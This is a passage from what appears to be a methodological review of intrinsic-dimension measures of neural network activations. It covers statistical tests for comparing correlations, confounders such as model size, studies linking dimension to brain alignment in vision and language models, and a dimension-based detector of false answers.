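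Layers and checkpoints are also ordered, which makes high correlations easy to get. If dimension falls steadily over ten checkpoints while accuracy rises steadily, their correlation will be close to −1 whatever the cause. Any other quantity that changes steadily during training, such as total electricity used, would correlate with accuracy just as strongly. Correlating the changes between consecutive checkpoints, or comparing several training runs at the same step, is more informative.

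Single inputs are easier to collect in large numbers, but results from different layers aren't independent. Across prompts, Viswanathan and colleagues found correlations above 0.6 between the dimension at inner layers and at the last layer. A result that appears at 32 layers is therefore much weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be.

### Testing whether local beats global

A test of whether local dimension predicts better than global dimension should examine the difference between their correlations with the outcome on the same cases. Finding that one correlation is significant and the other isn't is not enough to show that they differ. García-Pérez (2024) gives an example in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* Among 73 students on a programming course, the ratio of index to ring finger length on the right hand had a significant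 correlation of −0.22 with grades. The left-hand ratio had a correlation of −0.13, which was not significant. A direct test of the difference between the two correlations gave p = 0.46.

Suppose that across 20 models, local dimension correlates with an outcome at 0.8 and a global measure correlates with it at 0.6. Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

puts a correlation on a scale where its sampling error is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3) for N cases. Converted back, the 95 per cent intervals run from 0.55 to 0.92 for the local measure and from 0.21 to 0.82 for the global one. The overlap is large, but it doesn't settle the question. If the two measures rank the models almost identically, an unusual sample of models shifts both correlations together, and the difference between them varies much less than either one.

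Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, provide a test that allows for this:

Z = (z₁ − z₂) · √( (N − 3) / (2 · (1 − r_x) · h) )

h = (1 − f·m) / (1 − m), with f = (1 − r_x) / (2 · (1 − m))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the transformed correlations, r_x is the correlation between the two measures, and m is the mean of the two squared correlations with the outcome. If the formula for f gives more than 1, they use 1. In the example, z₁ is 1.099, z₂ is 0.693 and m is 0.5. The result depends on r_x:

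| Correlation between the measures | f | h | Z | Significant at 5 per cent (above 1.96)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | No |

Whether the same pair of correlations supports the claim therefore depends on how strongly the local and global measures correlate with each other. With 20 models, the difference between the pair is significant only if the two measures correlate at about 0.8 or higher. If they correlate at 0.5, it takes 39 models to reach significance. Readers can't check the comparison unless the paper reports the correlation between its local and global measures.

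Meng and colleagues' formula is an approximation, and they prefer the exact large-sample variance when a correlation reaches about 0.8, as it does here. Using it changes the two values to 3.0 and 1.4. García‐Pérez simulated ten tests for this situation and found five dependable, including Meng and colleagues' test. His first choice is a t test that Williams published in 1959, which gives 3.5 and 1.4. The free R package *cocor* can compare the correlations without the raw data. But all five tests assume normally distributed variables. In García‐Pérez's simulations, their false-positive rates became unacceptable for strongly skewed data, and a larger sample made this worse.

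If local dimension correlates negatively with an outcome and a global measure correlates positively, the ordinary test can give a significant difference even when the two correlations are similar in strength. García‐Pérez illustrates this with correlations of −0.22 and 0.17 in a sample of 100, where the two predictors correlate at −0.35. The ordinary test gives p = 0.018. Multiplying one predictor by −1 before testing restricts the comparison to strength, and gives p = 0.66.

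### Third variables

A correlation between dimension and an outcome may exist only because both depend on something else. The partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the part of each that a third variable c explains:

r_dy·c = (r_dy − r_dc · r_yc) / √( (1 − r_dc²) · (1 − r_yc²) )

where d is dimension and y is the outcome. Suppose dimension correlates with accuracy at −0.6 across models, but model size correlates with dimension at −0.7 and with accuracy at 0.8. The numerator is −0.6 + 0.56, or −0.04, and the partial correlation is −0.09. Almost nothing remains once size is taken out.

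The likeliest third variables in this field are these:

- Model size. Larger models tend to perform better, and their activations often have more coordinates. The logarithm of the parameter count is a better control than the count, because sizes span several orders of magnitude.
- Text length. A longer prompt adds points to a cloud made of its own tokens, and gives a last-token activation more context. Cutting all texts to one length removes the problem.
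- Surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues give a reason to expect a link with dimension. In a toy case where next-token probabilities are spread evenly over all possible distributions on D outcomes, the average entropy of the predictions is about log D − 0.42 when D is large, so more dimensions mean more uncertainty.
- Lexical diversity, which is easier to match between groups than to correct afterwards.
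- Vector norm, the length of each activation. Scaling every activation to length 1 and repeating the estimate shows how much differences in length matter.

Partial correlation removes only the linear influence of the third variable, and some of that influence remains if the variable is measured with error. Controlling for surprisal can also hide a real effect. If low dimension helped a model predict text, and better prediction made its answers more truthful, surprisal would be a step in the causal chain, and controlling for it would remove that part of dimension's effect. The partial correlation would still be useful because it shows whether dimension helps predict truthfulness beyond surprisal, which can already be calculated from the model's output probabilities.

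The global measure can also take the place of c. In the example with 20 models, where the two measures correlate at 0.5, the partial correlation of local dimension with the outcome, given the global measure, is 0.72 (p < 0.001). So local dimension adds information to the global measure, which is enough to justify computing both, even though the data don't show that local dimension is the better predictor.

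### Choosing k or the layer by the result

An analyst who tries many settings and reports the best will usually find a correlation, even if only by chance. Suppose dimension is unrelated to the outcome, and someone tests 32 layers on 20 models. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one significant correlation would be 81 per cent, and the largest correlation would typically have an absolute value of about 0.5. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figures are lower, but it is hard to say by how much. Trying several values of k at each layer raises them.

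Cheng and colleagues choose neighbour ranks without looking at the outcome, but their ranks can differ between the cases being compared. For Pythia-6.9B, Cheng and Antonello selected a GRIDE scale of 16 up to training step 2,000, 64 at steps 3,000 and 4,000, 32 from step 8,000 to step 32,000, and 16 again by step 64,000. A change in dimension between steps 2,000 and 3,000 could therefore come partly from the fourfold change in scale. Using one scale throughout, with the others as a check, avoids this problem as well as that of choosing a scale based on the outcome.

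If nobody can justify a setting in advance, held-out data can correct for the search. With models as cases:

1. Set aside one family of models, for example all sizes of Pythia.
2. Choose k and the layer on the remaining models, and fit a line that predicts the outcome from dimension.
3. Predict the outcomes of the family that was left out.
4. Repeat until every family has been left out once, and compare the squared errors with those from always predicting the average outcome of the remaining models.

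Squared error is safer here than correlation. If a measure is useless, its predictions for the held-out models will be close to the average outcome of the remaining models. That average is lowest when the held-out models have the highest outcomes, so the predictions can correlate negatively with the true outcomes purely because of how the average is calculated.

A permutation test is an alternative when the cases are independent. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the cases, repeats the whole search over k and layers, and records the largest correlation. The p-value is the share of a thousand such shuffles whose largest correlation matches or exceeds the one found in the real data. The test accounts for the similarity between layers because shuffling the outcomes leaves that similarity unchanged.

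There are usually enough single inputs to split them into separate parts for training a classifier, choosing settings and testing. Near-duplicates should stay in the same part. Viswanathan and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by giving their classifier the dimensions from all layers at once. They also train on one dataset and test on others, which is a harder test than a random split.

### Baselines and artificial clouds

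The two standard global baselines for local dimension are the participation ratio and the von Neumann entropy. Entropy is the more important one to outperform, because Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy closely follows GRIDE across layers.

For predictions about single inputs, another baseline is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space separates, say, true answers from false ones. If the dimension-based detector also learns from labels, both methods should get the same number of labelled examples. If the detector uses no labels, comparing it with the probe shows how much performance the user loses by not collecting them.

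The last baseline is the local estimator's own result on an artificial normal cloud with the same covariance matrix as the real activations. With real activations a₁, …, a_N and mean μ, each artificial point is

x = μ + (1/√(N − 1)) · Σ g_i · (a_i − μ)

where the g_i are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, drawn afresh for every point. The analyst generates N such points, runs the estimator with the same k, and repeats this perhaps 20 times to see how much the result varies. With few points, the participation ratio of an artificial cloud comes out lower than that of the real one, so it is worth checking that the two are close.

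TwoNN gives a dimension of about 2 for the paper ribbon with 60,000 points and about 3 for its artificial version, a slightly squashed ball. Even with a gap like this, the outcome may correlate as strongly with the artificial estimate as with the real one. The correlation test should therefore include the artificial estimate as one of the global measures.

Clusters of activations that share a final word can produce a gap even if the activations don't lie on a curved surface. Sampling from a separate normal distribution for each final word, with that word's own mean and covariance, preserves these clusters. Any gap that remains must come from something else, such as curvature within a cluster or unevenly distributed vector lengths.

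An artificial cloud has no counterpart to a particular activation, so for per-point estimates one can place the real activation in the cloud and measure the distances to its neighbours there. The dimension estimated from those distances is what the activation's position alone would give it. Activations far from the centre tend to have neighbours at similar distances, and therefore high estimates, even in a normally distributed cloud.

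### Shuffled data and untrained networks

Dimension studies have used several other controls. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) compared its estimates for image classifiers with linear estimates and with estimates from artificially linearised activations, untrained networks, and networks trained on random labels. For language models, Cheng and colleagues used shuffled text and untrained models, and found no mid-layer peak in the untrained models.

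Each control removes different structure from the data, so it can only rule out explanations that depend on the structure it keeps. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), a study of brain recordings, shuffled neurons between recording sessions, which removes correlations between them beyond those expected by chance. Shuffling each coordinate of the activations separately across texts would similarly show whether correlations between coordinates lower the dimension, but it also destroys the covariance matrix, so it can't separate local from global structure.

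Untrained networks are a useful control because low dimension can arise without learning. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) compared recordings from primate motor cortex with a model network whose connections were random. Cortical activity often stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so one movement yields only around ten independent samples. Once they included this limit, the random network's participation ratio was consistent with the recordings. They conclude that dimension alone can't distinguish random from structured wiring. A study of language models can run into the same problem if its clouds have few points.

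The outcome may also need a control if it is a score of similarity between networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) examines eight such measures on three image classifiers. When the inputs to the two networks were mismatched, so that no real correspondence remained, only three of the measures fell to zero. For one of the other five, the remaining score depends on the sample size and the eigenvalue spectrum. Dimension estimates depend on these too, so dimension could correlate with such a score even if the networks had nothing in common. Computing the score on mismatched pairs, with the same number of inputs, shows how much of the correlation arises this way.

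### Models from the same family

The intervals and tests above treat 20 models as independent, but models from one family usually share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of their training data. A family with unusually low dimension and high accuracy therefore adds several similar points to the plot.

A rough correction divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ_d·ρ_y, where m is the number of models per family, and ρ_d and ρ_y are the within-family correlations in dimension and outcome. With four families of five models and both correlations at 0.8, the divisor is 3.56, so the 20 models count as about 5.6 independent ones. The 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.8 is then −0.11 to 0.98, compared with 0.55 to 0.92 for 20 independent models.

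Taking one model from each family, as Cheng and colleagues did with five families, removes most of this dependence but leaves very few cases. Families also overlap in their training data. According to Cheng and colleagues, OPT, Pythia and OLMo all trained on mixtures that include web text, code and research papers. Another option is to compute the correlation separately within each family and check whether its sign is consistent. If dimension had no relation to the outcome, positive and negative correlations would be equally likely, so even if every family agreed, it would take six to bring the two-sided p-value below 0.05.

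### A protocol

1. Before measuring the outcome, write down the unit of comparison, the estimator, k, the layer and the direction of the expected correlation.
2. Build the point clouds with equal N, and match text length and lexical diversity.
3. On the same activations, compute the local estimate, the participation ratio, the entropy and the local estimator's result on at least 20 artificial normal clouds. For single inputs, add a linear probe.
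4. Record model size, surprisal and average vector norm for every case.
5. Repeat the estimates on an untrained copy of the model or on shuffled text. If the outcome is a similarity score, compute it on mismatched pairs as well.
6. If k or the layer is still open, choose it without the test cases, and hold out whole families or whole datasets.
7. Report the correlation of each measure with the outcome, with intervals, and the correlation between the measures. Test the difference with Williams's test or Meng and colleagues', after aligning the signs.
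8. Report the partial correlation of local dimension with the outcome, given the strongest global baseline, and then given each third variable.
9. Repeat the analysis within each family and with each family left out.
10. Limit the claim to the unit and the kind of model tested. A correlation across vision models is not evidence about the answers of one language model.

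## Predicting similarity between models and to the brain

Two studies from 2026 report opposite relationships between dimension and similarity to the brain. In vision models, Yu and colleagues found that lower local dimension goes with better prediction of human brain activity. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Emily Cheng, Aditya Vaidya and Richard Antonello report that the layers with the highest dimension predict brain activity best. Both studies estimated dimension from distances to near neighbours, so the conflict isn't simply between local and global measures.

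### The result in vision models

Yu and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains functional MRI (fMRI) scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers gave the same photographs to pretrained vision models and recorded one vector per image from each model. They scored each model's brain alignment in four steps:

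1. Split the images into a training set and a test set.
2. Find the 300 directions in which the model's vectors for the training images vary most (the leading principal components), and describe every image by its position along them. This gives every model the same number of predictors, whatever its ambient dimension.
3. For each voxel, fit a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, from those 300 numbers to the voxel's response.
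4. Predict the responses to the test images and compute R², the share of their variance that the predictions explain.

Alignment between two models is computed the same way, with one model's vectors in place of the voxels. The score averages both directions, because one model may predict another better than the reverse. Each model's single score is its alignment with the collection's most accurate model on ImageNet-1K, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

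Local dimension here is the arithmetic mean, over images, of MLE estimates at K = 100. Across ConvNeXt models, a family of convolutional networks, lower dimension correlated significantly with stronger alignment to the reference, stronger brain alignment and higher ImageNet accuracy. Models with low dimension also resembled each other more than models with high dimension did.

The main brain results concern the extrastriate body area, a region that responds strongly to human bodies. The noise ceiling is the highest score that the variability of the scans allows, and the typical model reached about 60 per cent of it in this region. Dimension correlated with brain alignment in every visual region the researchers examined, about as strongly in early regions as in later ones. Accuracy correlated only weakly with brain alignment in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but more strongly in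 later regions. Dimension therefore probably reflects something other than what makes a model accurate.

Low dimension also isn't enough to make two models similar. Pairs of models from different families aligned much less than pairs from the same family, even though average dimension did not differ systematically between families.

The paper doesn't make clear how many ConvNeXt models its main analysis used. Its tables list 60, of which 24 were trained on images paired with text, but its comparison across families mentions only 20, alongside 20 ResNets, 8 ResMLPs and 3 vision transformers. Most likely, the main analysis used all 60 and the comparison used a subset. Even 60 models would provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many are closely related. Judging by their names, four share pretrained weights with the reference model and differ from it only in fine-tuning or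 image size, so they would align closely with it whatever their dimension.

### Local against global in the vision study

Yu and colleagues claim in their ICML 2026 abstract that global measures miss these effects. They use "global" to mean a large K or a random sample of images, and they did not compute the participation ratio, the von Neumann entropy or any other covariance-based measure.

As K increased, the estimated dimension fell and its correlations with all three outcomes weakened. Two other neighbour-based estimators gave the same pattern, and some correlations changed sign at large K. The control with a fixed number of points suggests that scale plays a role. Dimension stayed negatively correlated with alignment and accuracy over a range of K among the 1,000 nearest neighbours of one image, but the correlations were weaker and depended on K among 1,000 images from the whole dataset.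 The paper does not test whether the local and global correlations differ significantly.

The comparison across families fits the local interpretation less well. For each outcome, Yu and colleagues used the K that performed best, which was 50 for accuracy and for alignment between models but 1,000 for brain alignment. If the smallest scales predicted brain alignment best, a small K should have performed best there too. The advantage of local estimates may therefore hold only for accuracy and alignment between models.

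The main text reports a negative correlation between dimension and brain alignment, but an appendix describes it as significantly positive in all eight participants. This may be a wording error, but other correlations changed sign with K, so the discrepancy could also come from the value of K used in the appendix.

The results within other families rest on small differences in brain alignment. Across the 20 ResNets, R² in the body area ranges from 0.199 to 0.225. Among the eight ResMLPs, the two trained without labels score 0.216 and 0.228, while the other six score between 0.170 and 0.188, so those two will largely determine any correlation within the family.

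### How much model size explains

Larger models tended to have lower dimension and higher accuracy. The logarithm of the parameter count correlated with dimension at −0.756 and with accuracy at 0.949. If dimension and accuracy were related only through model size, they would still correlate at −0.717, the product of those two correlations.

Putting the two values into the partial-correlation formula shows what remains once size is held fixed:

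r_dy·c = (r_dy + 0.717) / 0.206

where r_dy is the ordinary correlation between dimension and accuracy. The result is very sensitive to r_dy:

| Correlation between dimension and accuracy | Partial correlation with size held fixed |
|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.33 |
| −0.717 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.16 |
| −0.80 | −0.40 |
| −0.85 | −0.64 |

A correlation of −0.75 would be strong, but the partial correlation after controlling for size would be very small. For the partial correlation to be significant at the 5 per cent level, the ordinary correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.81 with 20 models, or about −0.77 with 60. This calculation assumes that all three correlations come from the same models. Yu and colleagues report no partial correlations.

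Model size is a weaker confounder for the alignment results. It correlates with the two alignment scores at 0.509 and 0.624, so on its own it would produce correlations between dimension and alignment of only −0.38 and −0.47. Training data could account for more of the relationship, since models pretrained on larger datasets also had lower dimension, stronger alignment and higher accuracy.

The alignment score may also favour models with low linear dimension. Suppose two models agree on only ten directions. An R² that weights directions by their variance can reach 0.9 if those ten carry 90 per cent of the variance in the target model's vectors, but only 0.5 if they carry half. A model with its variance concentrated in a few directions could therefore score higher without having more in common with the reference. This effect can't explain brain alignment, because the target voxels are the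 same for every model.

Yu and colleagues suggest instead that accurate networks tend to end training in flat regions of the loss landscape, where many parameter settings perform almost equally well, and that networks from the same flat region should have similar activations. They did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that the theoretical reason local dimension matters remains unclear.

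### The opposite result in language models

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello compared the layers within each model rather than whole models. They studied six language models (three sizes each of OPT and Pythia) and three speech models (two sizes of WavLM and the encoder of Whisper-large). The brain data came from people listening to English podcasts. Three people listened for about 20 hours each in an fMRI scanner. Another nine listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes on the surface of their brains recorded electrical activity (electrocorticography, or ECoG).

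For the language models, the researchers took the activation at each word of a podcast, given the preceding context, and fitted ridge regressions to predict the activity at each voxel or electrode from each layer. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity on held-out data. They ran GRIDE on passages from the Pile, not on the podcasts.

Across the layers of all six language models, the rank correlation between a layer's dimension and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. Within single models, 11 of the 12 correlations (one per model and recording method) were between 0.82 and 0.97. The exception was Pythia-160m on fMRI, with a non-significant 0.33. The correlation was weaker in the speech models, at 0.40 for fMRI and 0.29 for ECoG. The smaller WavLM model showed no significant correlation, which the researchers attribute to its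 resemblance to brain areas that process sound rather than meaning.

They also tested a rival explanation, that language models resemble the brain because both predict upcoming words. They fitted a linear map from each layer to the model's final layer and used it to compute next-token surprisal. In the language models, surprisal fell steadily with depth, but prediction of brain responses peaked 40 to 70 per cent of the way through. In a regression on dimension and surprisal, an increase of one standard deviation in dimension went with an increase of 0.63 standard deviations in fMRI prediction, and surprisal had no effect. For ECoG, the coefficients were 0.97 for dimension and 0.26 for surprisal.

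Surprisal is a weak baseline, though, because it moves in one direction through the layers and can't match a quantity that peaks in the middle. Dimension also peaks in the middle, so it can correlate with such a quantity more easily. For example, two triangular curves over 24 layers, one peaking at layer 12 and the other at layer 15, have a correlation of 0.70, which would be highly significant under a permutation test that treats layers as interchangeable.

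Changes during training are better evidence that the match isn't only an effect of depth. In Pythia-6.9b, the dimension peak moved between layers during training and settled close to the layers that best predicted the brain. Across layers and checkpoints together, dimension correlated with brain prediction at 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG. But dimension and brain prediction both grow during training, which raises these correlations. The GRIDE scale also varied between checkpoints.

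The pattern across the brain also fits an explanation based on meaning. For OPT-1.3b, the voxels and electrodes that the model predicted best tended to show the strongest relationship between dimension and prediction quality. Most of them lie in frontal and temporal areas that process language.

### Whether language models need a local measure

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello state that linear measures of dimension gave weaker results than GRIDE. Their appendix supports this only partly. The table gives the correlations across layers with fMRI prediction for one participant:

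| Model | GRIDE | Principal components needed for 99% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| OPT-13b | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.05 |

Counting principal components did better than GRIDE in two of the four models. The participation ratio was close to GRIDE in the OPT models but failed in Pythia-6.9b, where it generally increased with depth instead of peaking in the middle. If GRIDE had been compared only with the participation ratio, it would have looked far better in that model. The component count and the von Neumann entropy give minor directions more weight than the participation ratio does, and Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy follows GRIDE closely. Differences in minor directions may therefore explain much of GRIDE's success, in which case a global measure would be enough.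 However, the researchers add that the linear measures were poor at tracking how well probes could recover meaning.

### Changing the model

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also fine-tuned the smaller WavLM model so that its ninth layer predicted a participant's fMRI responses better, and repeated this for each of the three participants. Brain prediction improved, a linear regression recovered more information about word meaning from the activations, and the estimated dimension rose. This shows that training on brain data can raise dimension, but not that raising dimension improves brain prediction.

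In a second fine-tuning run, the researchers trained the same layer to predict the activations of Llama-3-8B. The layer again became better at predicting brain activity and carried more information about meaning, but its dimension did not rise.

The researchers also raised dimension without adding learned structure, by assigning each word a random vector and passing it through a random nonlinear map with 128 to 2,048 outputs. Brain prediction improved as dimension rose, but the correlation between predicted and measured fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of trained models had lower dimension and correlations above 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. They also call it necessary for good brain prediction, but the Llama experiment doesn't support that claim.

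### Captions and visual cortex

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (July 2026), Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues used language models to predict brain responses to 906 photographs from captions. The responses came from the same dataset that Yu and colleagues used. Each photograph had one caption by a person and five by different vision-language models, and the participants did not see the captions. The best caption vectors predicted responses in regions selective for faces, bodies and places almost as well as vision-model features did.

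Bavaresco and colleagues then compared GRIDE estimates with brain prediction at every layer of Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, two language models fine-tuned to represent the meaning of whole texts. Brain prediction peaked just after the last high-dimensional phase, at layers 26 to 29 in Qwen3 and 31 to 35 in KaLM. In the podcast study, the peaks in dimension and brain prediction roughly coincided. Bavaresco and colleagues report no correlation between the curves.

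Scoring the match with representational similarity analysis gave different best layers. This method measures whether pairs of images with similar brain responses also have captions with similar vectors. By this measure, Qwen3 matched the face- and body-selective regions best at layer 24 but the place-selective region at layer 31, well after the high-dimensional phase. So the relationship between dimension and brain similarity can depend on the brain region and the scoring method, even for the same model and images.

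The point cloud may also have affected the estimates, because it contained six captions for each photograph (5,436 in total) and captions of the same photograph probably lie close together. If so, a caption's five nearest neighbours all describe its own photograph. By Osman and colleagues' counting rule, GRIDE would then measure variation among captions of one photograph when the farther neighbour is the 2nd or 4th, a mix of this variation and differences between photographs when it is the 8th, and only differences between photographs from the 16th onwards. The dimension curve may therefore differ across the 12 scales at which Bavaresco and colleagues computed estimates.

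### High linear dimension in vision models

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) had found earlier, in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, that higher dimension helps vision models predict the brain. They examined 568 layers from convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, trained on a variety of tasks. They measured each layer's "effective dimensionality" (the participation ratio) on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, then fitted linear models to predict recordings from monkey visual cortex and human fMRI scans from the layer's activations. The monkey data covered 168 recording sites and 3,200 images.

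Layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted responses to new images, even after controlling for layer depth and the number of parameters in the network. Higher effective dimensionality also correlated with better performance at learning new image categories.

Elmoznino and Bonner used a simulation to show why models with higher-dimensional activations can predict brain responses better. A linear regression can pick out the useful directions in a model's activations and ignore the others. A model whose activations vary in only one direction can explain at most one dimension of the brain's responses, and only if that direction is relevant to them. A model with many strong directions is more likely to include useful ones. In the simulation, this advantage appears when models differ widely in dimension and all overlap with the brain to some extent. If models instead differ mainly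 in which directions they encode, dimension has little effect on how well they predict brain responses.

The paper also warns against comparing effective dimensionality between architectures, because architecture can change it independently of learning, and normalisation can rescale the variance of any direction.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Yu and colleagues, because a point cloud can have low local dimension but high linear dimension. Suppose 50 line segments of equal length cross at right angles at their midpoints, with points spread evenly along them. Nearly every point has a local dimension of 1, but the participation ratio is 50. Adding another such segment at right angles to the rest raises the participation ratio to 51 and leaves the local dimension unchanged. A vision model's activations could have a similar shape if they differed widely between many kinds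 of image and varied little within each kind.

Some evidence suggests that the two measures diverge in real vision networks. *Dimensionality Mismatch Between Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that linear dimension increases in most of them, but only for pooled features (such as averages over image positions), while nonlinear dimension collapses in later layers. Computing the participation ratio for Yu and colleagues' models would show whether the models with the lowest local dimension also have high linear dimension.

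### Local dimension shared between language models

Language models can also be similar in local dimension itself. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) studied token embeddings in the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They estimated a token's local dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance among its 1,200 nearest tokens. They did this for the same 500 tokens in every model of a family, then correlated the estimates between models. The correlations were often high within GPT-2 and Llama 3 but low within Gemma 2.

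This finding concerns similarity between tokens' dimensions, so it doesn't show that a model's average dimension predicts its similarity to other models. It also provides no evidence that local dimension captures anything a global comparison would miss, since Gemma 2 still showed low similarity when Lee and colleagues compared the angles between all pairs of 20,000 tokens.

The estimates are hard to interpret as dimensions. In GPT-2 medium, the published examples range from 508 for the token "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit". The same method gave 611 for random points from a normal distribution, so some tokens have about the same dimension as random data. The relative values are more informative, because tokens with higher dimensions tended to have less coherent nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "56" were other numbers, and those of "Nissan", at 599, were other car makers.

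### Why the signs differ

The studies of brain prediction differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What it compares | Input to the models | Measure | Data used to estimate dimension | Relationship with brain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Models | Images | MLE | Images from the brain experiment | Negative |
| Elmoznino and Bonner | Layers from many models | Images | Participation ratio | Other images | Positive |
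| Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello | Mainly layers within a model | Text or speech | GRIDE | Other text or speech | Positive |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | Layers within a model | Captions | GRIDE | Captions of images from the brain experiment | Best layers just after high dimension |

Comparing models instead of layers could be enough to reverse the sign of the relationship. Yu and colleagues used one set of vectors per model, so their data can't show what happens across layers. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello had several layers per model but only six language models, too few for a reliable comparison between models. Elmoznino and Bonner still found a positive relationship after controlling for depth in a collection of many different networks, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. But they used a linear measure of dimension, so their result doesn't show how local dimension would behave.

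The difference between images and text is also untested. A negative relationship isn't inevitable with the Natural Scenes Dataset, since Bavaresco and colleagues used the same scans and found the best predictions near high-dimensional layers. But they changed both the kind of model and the unit of comparison, so we can't tell from their study which change matters.

Both studies tested the effect of scale directly. In the vision study, correlations weakened and sometimes changed sign as K increased. In the language study, halving or doubling the GRIDE scale left the correlations strongly positive in every model that had shown a strong correlation at the original scale. The language study's main estimates used farther neighbours ranked between 32 and 256, a range that includes the vision study's K = 100. Neighbour rank alone therefore can't explain the opposite signs, although the same rank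 may correspond to different distances in the two kinds of model.

The choice between linear and neighbour-based measures probably doesn't explain them either, because both kinds of measure usually gave positive correlations in language models. It is still a plausible reason why the two vision studies disagree.

The choice of data for estimating dimension is the easiest difference to test, because testing it requires no new brain recordings. Yu and colleagues used the photographs that participants saw, whereas Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used unrelated text. The caption study used descriptions of the photographs and did not find a negative relationship. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello cite a 2023 study of audio models by Greta Tuckute and colleagues, which measured linear dimension on the sounds from the brain experiment and found a weak positive correlation. No study in the table estimates dimension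 for the same models on both the experiment's stimuli and unrelated data.

Running GRIDE and the participation ratio at every layer of the 60 ConvNeXt models would help distinguish between several of these explanations. If local dimension correlated positively with brain prediction across the layers of each model but negatively across models, the likely cause of the conflict would be whether layers or models were compared. If it correlated negatively in both cases, the difference between image and language models would be the more likely cause.

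## Predicting false answers and harmful prompts

Language models sometimes write fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. Dimension estimates might help to detect them without an answer key. In 2024, a detector based on this idea outperformed competing methods on two language models, but in a 2026 test on newer models it performed close to chance. A related method estimates the dimension of the tokens in a single prompt. It separated malicious from harmless prompts with at least 90 per cent accuracy, though simpler differences between the prompts may explain part of that accuracy.

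### A detector for false answers

Yin and colleagues expected true answers to resemble natural language, which is highly structured, and therefore to have a low dimension. They argued that a false answer mixes the human text of the prompt with text fabricated by the model, which should raise the dimension around the answer.

The experiments used Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA provide only a question, while CoQA and TydiQA also provide a passage that contains the answer. The detector ran the MLE or GeoMLE on each answer's last-token activation and its 500 nearest neighbours, and treated the answers with the highest estimated dimension as the most likely to be false.

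The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen true one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The main method compared against it was semantic entropy, which has the model answer each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same, and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

| Test | Model size | GeoMLE | MLE | Semantic entropy |
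|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four datasets, no examples in the prompt | 7B | 0.746 | 0.737 | 0.694 |
| Average of four datasets, no examples in the prompt | 13B | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA, five examples | 7B | 0.791 | 0.761 | 0.781 |
| TriviaQA, five examples | 13B | 0.793 | 0.777 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA, five examples | 7B | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| HotpotQA, five examples | 13B | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.781 |

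Without examples in the prompt, both versions of the detector scored higher than semantic entropy on average. With five solved examples, GeoMLE's AUROC was at most 0.010 higher than that of semantic entropy and was lower in one of four comparisons, while the plain MLE's was lower in three. An AUROC from 2,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.01, so most of these gaps are too small to rank the methods. The dimension detector takes less computation because it needs one answer per question instead of ten, although it also needs a few hundred answers to other questions as neighbours.

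The evidence for the mixing hypothesis is weaker than the detection results. Yin and colleagues gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. In all five examples they publish, the mixed answer had a higher estimate at the last token than both the human answer and the model's own. When the estimates were averaged over all tokens, the mixed answer had the highest in only one example. Some of the mixed answers were odd, such as "ZIP PER1" for the inventor of the zip fastener, so unusual wording could have raised their estimates.

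They also compared false answers with human-written correct ones at each position in the answer, and the human answers had lower estimates throughout. But the neighbours in that comparison came from another set of correct answers, which the human answers were bound to resemble more than the false ones did. Mixing alone also can't explain why the model's false answers differ from its true ones, because both are machine-written continuations of human prompts.

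### Neighbours from the whole dataset

The detector improved as Yin and colleagues increased the number of neighbours, and it worked best when that number approached the size of the dataset. An estimate that uses every other answer reduces to

d̂ = 1 / ( log r_max − mean of log r_j )

where r_max is the distance to the farthest answer and the mean runs over the distances to all the others. This number depends on where an answer lies relative to the whole cloud.

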